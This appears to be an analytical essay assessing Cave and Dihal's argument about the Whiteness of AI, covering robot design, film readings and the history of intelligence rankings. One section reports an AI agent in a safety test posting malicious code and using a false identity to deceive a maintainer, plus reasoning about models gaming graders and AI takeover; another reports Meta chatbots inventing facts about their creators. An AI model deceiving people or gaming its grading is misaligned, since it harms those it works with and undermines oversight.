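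This is a problem for the second explanation. If people give a machine the race they associate with its qualities, an obedient household robot should look Black or Brown, and hardly any do. Perhaps intelligence matters more than servitude when people imagine a machine, or perhaps designers now avoid an image like Rastus because they know it would cause outrage. If designers do avoid such images, some of the Whiteness of robots results from caution about racism. Only Cave and Dihal's third explanation, the White utopia, deals with servants directly.

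### The diversity dilemma

Sparrow argues that if people see humanlike robots as having a race, either choice of race repeats a racist pattern. Making only White robots treats White people as the standard human beings. But companies build most social robots to obey, so a Black or Brown robot represents a Black or Brown servant. Sparrow calls the present situation "indefensible", but he finds the prospect of a class of machines that people see as Black or Brown servants even more troubling. Cave and Dihal took up the problem in 2021 and called it the diversity dilemma.

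The problem depends on two assumptions, that people see the machine as having a race and that the machine is a servant. Cave and Dihal discuss three possible solutions, each of which involves either dropping one of these assumptions or trying to change how the audience interprets the machine.

Sparrow favours removing race from robots. Monash University's *Does robotics have a race problem?* quotes his suggestion that designers make robots non-humanoid "or, for instance, blue". Silver and teal were popular in He and colleagues' experiments, which is encouraging for this approach, and the team recommends an openly non-human finish, such as metallic silver, for very humanlike robots. But the team also compares the wish for a neutral robot to colour-blindness, the attempt to deal with race by ignoring it. Sparrow himself doubts the remedy, because people might see any robot in a service role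 as Black or Brown unless it is white, and they might see a silver one as White. Removing race is also harder with voice assistants, because a voice must have some accent.

Removing race may also have a drawback. Liao, He and He (2020), in *Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations*, randomly assigned 212 people to a chatbot persona of their own race, one of another race, or a control group. Sharing a race with the chatbot affected how close people felt to it, how comfortable they were confiding in it and whether they wanted to continue. Cave and Dihal report that the benefits were particularly strong for Black participants, but they describe the method as letting users select an avatar. Random assignment is better evidence than letting users choose, because the results can't be due to people who care more about race choosing differently.

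Later results from co-author Jiangen He are less simple. In the robot-choice experiments, Asian participants who picked the medium-toned robot gave emotional reasons, such as that it looked friendly, 46.4% of the time. Black participants who picked the dark robot gave practical reasons 75.2% of the time, and the researchers conclude that offering a "Dark mode" will not by itself create trust. In the experiment without workers, Black participants chose the dark robot 31.8% of the time for the construction site but only 2.9% for the hospital, so they had no general preference for a matching colour. Participants were choosing between drawings, though, and a person who talks to a chatbot about their mental health may want something different.

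The second way out is to criticise the stereotype openly. Maeve begins *Westworld* as the madam of a brothel, a role the park's White owners assigned to her, and part of the plot is her escape from it. Park agrees that *Westworld* and *Humans* expose the racial fantasies behind such roles, though she notes that Maeve's power remains tied to her role as a seductress. This remedy suits fiction, but a robot that greets customers in a shop has no story through which to criticise the stereotype.

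Casting powerful AI as non-White, as *Outside the Wire* does, avoids the link with servitude and needs no commentary within the story. Park objects that a change of casting can leave everything else unchanged. *Futurama*'s Mexican-built robot Bender is a drunken gambler, and he would still have been one with a Mexican voice actor. Cave and Dihal agree, so they want the role to change along with the actor. Companies could apply the idea to machines with some authority, such as tutors or medical advisers, but it would not resolve the dilemma for machines that exist to take orders. The IBM researchers met a further obstacle, concluding that they could not make the general public hear their voice as African American without using stereotypes that the African American participants had asked them to avoid.

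Liv, the Black character that Meta withdrew, shows what can go wrong when a company gives a product a racial identity. When the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked the chatbot about its creators, it said they were ten White men, one White woman and one Asian man (Morrow, *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*, 2025). In another answer, it said the creators had "lacked diverse references" (Axios, *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar*, 2025). These answers are weak evidence for the first explanation, that White makers produce what they know, because chatbots often invent such details. When Morrow questioned another Meta character, "Grandpa Brian", a supposed African American retiree from Harlem, it first credited African American lead developers, then an Indian American one, and it cited a charity that does not exist. Meta said it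 was removing the accounts because a bug prevented people from blocking them. Its spokesperson did not respond when Morrow asked whether Brian's story was credible.

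## What the argument says about hopes and fears of superior machines

Cave and Dihal draw on stories about machines that surpass humans to argue that people associate power with Whiteness. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) and the film *WALL-E* (2008), machines leave people with nothing to do. In the *Terminator* films, machines turn on humanity.

### Overtaken by a superior self

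Cave and Dihal argue that White audiences imagine superior machines as exaggerated versions of themselves, such as the muscular Arnold Schwarzenegger in *The Terminator* or the beautiful Alicia Vikander in *Ex Machina*. In their view, White people do not give superior beings the features of races they regard as inferior, and it is "unimaginable to a White audience" that Black machines will surpass them.

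"Unimaginable" is too strong, and one of the paper's own examples counts against it. In the late nineteenth century, when many Westerners feared a "Yellow Peril" from Asia, science fiction writers gave alien invaders East Asian features. White readers could evidently imagine non-White beings conquering them. Cave and Dihal could answer that those invaders were dangerous but not superior, but the same is mostly true of the Terminator, which is strong and very hard to kill. The choice of a White actor to play the Terminator doesn't settle the question either, since a mostly White film industry that casts White stars by default would also produce a White Terminator.

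Park disagrees with Cave and Dihal about what this Terminator represents. Park calls him a "dark" character who appears in the shadows at night, often among dark metal androids whose eyes glow red like his. He has come to murder a White woman whose White child will save humanity. Hollywood had often cast Schwarzenegger as a grotesquely muscled outsider, as in *Conan the Barbarian*. Park therefore thinks the film is less about White intelligence than about the fear that "savages" will overtake a morally superior White humanity.

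Cave and Dihal respond in a footnote to their 2021 reply, following Dyer, who saw a bodybuilder's physique as the product of thought and planning. For them, Schwarzenegger's muscles represent the mind's conquest of the body, an ability White people have claimed for themselves. They add that the Terminators can complete their missions only by passing as White, which gives them privileges and access.

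The two sides interpret the Terminator's muscles differently, but neither offers evidence of how audiences see them. The point about passing is stronger because it comes from the plot, but it gives the Terminator a practical reason to look White, unrelated to superiority. If Park is right, White audiences can imagine a "dark" machine overpowering them, and one of Cave and Dihal's main examples counts against their claim.

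### Slave revolts with White rebels

Dihal examined robot uprisings more closely in *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter of *AI Narratives* (2020). She compares the history of slave revolts with three works of fiction: Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels (2014 to 2016). She argues that people who achieved a life of ease in the past did so by making an exploited underclass work for them. Replacing that underclass with machines raises no such moral problem as long as the machines do only physical work, but a machine with a mind might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were. Dihal writes that uprising stories are "not about the technology itself" and reflect much older accounts of intelligent people used as tools (quoted in Henrickson's 2020 review of the book).

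The link with American slavery is probably stronger in American fiction. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, says that *R.U.R.* reminds him of European Marxism. In American robot stories he sees *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and Nat Turner's 1831 slave rebellion in Virginia.

Davidson, in *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans*, draws from Dihal's chapter the paradox that people imagine machines both as less than human, because they are tools, and as more than human, because they are smarter and stronger. The White racial frame would make the tool Black and the superior being White. Cave and Dihal observe that even in stories that clearly follow the pattern of a slave revolt, such as *Blade Runner*, the rebels are White. They infer that audiences are meant to see the machines as truly superior, or at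 least as worthy opponents.

Film scholars have proposed another reason for *Blade Runner*'s White rebels. The film repeatedly alludes to African American history but has no Black characters, and the rebels' leader, Roy Batty, is exaggeratedly white. Kaja Silverman argues that this shows how arbitrary slavery is, since the slaves look just like the masters. Brian Locke replies that showing slavery to be arbitrary does not make a film progressive, and he objects to a "superior" White man standing in for an oppressed minority. Mika (2020) describes the dispute in *Versklavte Replikanten und die Konstruktion von »Whiteness« in Blade Runner*, a German study of the film and its 2017 sequel, and sides with Silverman.

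If Silverman is right, the rebels are White because the film criticises slavery, and Batty's Whiteness need not mean that he is superior. But her reading also partly supports Cave and Dihal, because a White slave seems arbitrary only to viewers who find a Black slave less surprising, and that expectation is part of the White racial frame.

### Ranking minds and fearing a higher one

These arguments are all about stories and do not cover the technical case that a real superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, would be dangerous. Cave came closer to that subject in another paper from the same year, *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), which argues that Western thinkers have long used intelligence to justify some people's power over others. Aristotle held that a man without reason "is a slave by nature". For most of the next two thousand years Europeans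 justified power mainly by birth or divine right, until colonial powers revived Aristotle's argument.

Scientists later quantified the ranking. In 1869 Francis Galton, who later coined the word "eugenics", tried to show that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success. During the First World War, American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham, one of the psychologists, used the results to rank "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom, though he later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

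Cave thinks this history helps explain the fear of superintelligence. People who have absorbed the idea that the more intelligent are natural masters will expect a more intelligent machine to enslave them. He uses the same idea to explain the AI scholar Kate Crawford's 2016 remark that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men. Such men have long justified their position by claiming superior intelligence. A more intelligent machine would force them to give up either that position or the idea that justified it. Cave suggests that people outside this elite may worry less, since others who claim to be superior already oppress them.

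Crawford's remark is weak evidence about who is afraid. Cave says that the same group also dominates debate about the opportunities of AI, so its members may just be the most vocal about AI in general. A survey comparing the fears of different groups would be a better test.

### Whether the fear is justified

The fear could be justified even if Cave is right about where it comes from. Someone who fears floods because of the story of Noah may still live on a flood plain. The origin of a belief undermines it only if the person has no better reason to hold it. Cave does not appear to claim otherwise. The Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge reports that in a talk he traced doomsday views of AI only "in part" to how people have understood intelligence.

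The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different kind of reason in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano told the audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military.

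Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the reasoning behind this. Training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is not the same as helping people, so the model may learn to game the grading. Human graders will find this harder to detect as models become more intelligent than they are. Christiano's example came from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, then used a false identity to help persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. Discussing possible remedies in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano says he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

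The test shows that a model may deceive people to complete a task. It does not establish an even chance of takeover, which is Christiano's own estimate. But he does not assume that the more intelligent have a right to rule, and his reasoning would apply equally to a program without a face, voice or race.

Christiano's worry also has little in common with the usual uprising story. Gabriel Recchia, who wrote the last chapter of *AI Narratives*, contrasts screen robots that rebel with real systems that follow their instructions in unwanted ways, and Christiano's worry is closer to the second. Henrickson recounts one of Recchia's examples, an AI that lobs a pancake to keep it in the air as long as possible.

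Cultural history also explains the timing of such fears poorly. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says Christiano has long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In Toronto, he said that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming. Ideas that go back to Aristotle cannot explain why he became more worried in 2026.

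Cave's history is more relevant to a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures. Hinton said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He assumes that control tends to follow from intelligence. Colonial history is a poor example of that, because colonial powers conquered with better weapons and transport and used their claims to superior intellect to justify the conquest. But the colonial argument was about who deserved to rule, while Hinton is predicting what a machine could do, so the history is a reason to examine his assumption but does not refute it.

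People who agree about the size of a risk can still disagree about how much attention it deserves. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar point about discussions of artificial general intelligence, including a well-known statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. It treats the values behind such statements as choices open to legitimate disagreement, not as flaws. Cave's criticism is strongest as a contribution to that disagreement. But a takeover of the kind Christiano describes would also endanger people outside the elite, even if affluent white men talked about it most.

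### The White utopia

Cave and Dihal's third explanation concerns the hope that AI will bring a life of ease by taking over "dirty, dull, or dangerous" work. Citing bell hooks and Jennifer Rhee, they point out that wealthier people already owe much of their leisure to working-class women of colour, whom employers treat as invisible. hooks quotes a White heiress who grew up with Black servants and realised that most White people saw them only as "a pair of hands offering a drink on a silver tray". Cave and Dihal infer that White employers find contact with such servants distasteful and would prefer to avoid it. Since people expect AI to do any kind of work, it seems to make people of colour unnecessary in every role, and if the machines are also White, nothing in the imagined future is a reminder of the people they replaced.

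Employment figures could easily show who does domestic work, but Cave and Dihal rely on critical theorists instead. They have better support for the claim that imagined futures leave out people of colour. De Witt Douglas Kilgore found this omission in mid-twentieth-century American visions of life in space, and Rhee found that advertisements for household robots show white middle-class families at leisure.

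The claim about distaste is an interpretation. Cave and Dihal support it with a long history of propaganda that associated people of colour with dirt and disease, but they cite no evidence that buyers of household robots feel this distaste. Many people may want a robot because it costs less than a cleaner, or because they dislike having anyone else in the house.

The argument also only partly explains the machines' colour. A wish to avoid non-White servants could explain why hardly any robots are Black or Brown, but not why designers choose White machines over machines with no race. A silver robot or a dishwasher can replace a human servant just as well as a White android.

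Earlier fantasies of mechanical service did not always leave Black people out, either. In *The American Robot*, the historian Dustin Abnet describes Westinghouse's 1930s robot Rastus as in effect a "boy" slave for his engineer master. Westinghouse evidently thought a Black servant would entertain its audiences. Cave and Dihal could reply that the fantasy has changed since then, but they would need to explain when and why.

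*Blade Runner* fits their account better. According to Mika, scholars generally agree that most White residents of the film's Los Angeles have moved to space colonies, leaving behind a mostly Asian city. The replicants work as slaves in those colonies, so White settlers live there with White machines. The film treats this arrangement as unjust, which suggests the fantasy was already familiar enough in 1982 for a film to criticise it.

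Cave and Dihal extend the argument to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to overcome the limits of the human body through technology. They argue that people in a culture that values mind over body may come to resent sex, pregnancy and birth, and so want a future without women as well. They connect this with the "White Crisis", the fear that other races will outnumber White people by having more children. If people think of AI as a kind of offspring, the White man can continue through it without anyone he considers inferior.

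This is the most speculative part of the paper. The fear was real. Cave quotes Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet intelligence test in 1916, complaining about the "unusually prolific breeding" of people he considered inferior. But this does not show that transhumanists share the fear, and Cave and Dihal quote none who do. In a legal essay on race and technology, Arnett (2024) makes the more modest claim that promoters present generative AI as a step towards a transhumanist future free of humanity's biggest flaws. People could find that promise attractive for reasons unrelated to race.

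Park doubts that White machines would make their owners feel better. She thinks servants threaten White people's sense of moral purity by reminding them that others work to provide their leisure. White plastic cannot remove the resulting guilt, because the work continues elsewhere. She cites Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's study of how Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is produced, and concludes that the need for dirty labour grows as the technology spreads.

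Cave and Dihal largely agree. They say that White machines might make White people feel less guilty, but people of colour still do the work, now offshore and out of sight. They therefore want stories that show AI as a product of resources, labour and data, not as an independent humanoid built by a lone genius. Their example is Alex Rivera's film *Sleep Dealer* (2008), in which Americans see the robots working in the United States but never the Mexican workers who operate them from their home towns.

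This concession helps the argument because, if the White utopia is a fantasy about what White people see, it no longer matters that real AI depends on human labour. But Park still explains the fantasy by guilt, where the original explanation was distaste. If guilt is the main motive, people should be more comfortable with well-paid human servants, whereas distaste would remain whatever the wages. Neither side offers evidence to decide between the two explanations.

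### The three harms

Of the harms they describe, Cave and Dihal are most confident that pictures of White machines reinforce the prejudice that produced them. If the pictures also affect careers and hiring, a uniform workforce may keep making products that favour its own group.

The best evidence for this is research Cave cites on academic disciplines in the United States. Disciplines whose members believe success requires brilliance, including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans. A separate study found that managers in organisations that call themselves meritocratic favoured men over women who performed equally well. Both findings suggest that ideas about intelligence affect who enters a field and who gets ahead. Neither study tested whether pictures of White robots have this effect. Testing that would require showing people different pictures and comparing their career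 plans or hiring decisions.

The second harm is that White machines could rank above people of colour in a social hierarchy. Cave and Dihal mention automation bias, people's tendency to trust suggestions from automated systems over those from humans. They "speculate" that this bias will be worse when the system seems White and the humans offering rival suggestions are not. This is plausible for a robot or a talking assistant, but much automated decision-making about welfare, credit or policing is done by software with no face or voice, and officials may trust its output without imagining that the software has a race.

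Cave and Dihal warn that debate about AI could focus on the risks and opportunities for White middle-class men. They point to the common view that earlier automation mainly affected manual workers, while AI threatens office jobs. Cave attributes this view to the old association of intelligence with the professions, which makes an intelligent machine seem like a rival to lawyers and scientists. He grants that the fear may be partly legitimate, but cites research suggesting that AI is more likely to harm people who are already marginalised.

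The research Cave relies on does not show that the concern about jobs is misplaced. It consists of books by Ruha Benjamin, Virginia Eubanks, Safiya Noble and Cathy O'Neil, published between 2016 and 2019, which are mainly about biased or unfair automated systems rather than job losses. Lawyers could be more likely to lose work to AI even if poor families are more likely to lose benefits because of it. The books also predate chatbots that can draft contracts and write code, so they cannot show whose work AI affects in 2026. Fears for professional jobs may be better founded now than when Cave was writing.

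But white men do not hold all those jobs, so a threat to office work could also harm people of colour. Ajunwa (2024) asks whether the AI revolution will raise the economic status of Black workers. To judge whether concern is going to the wrong people, researchers would need two things that Cave and Dihal do not provide: recent figures on job losses and wages by race and occupation, and a count of whose jobs the public debate discusses.
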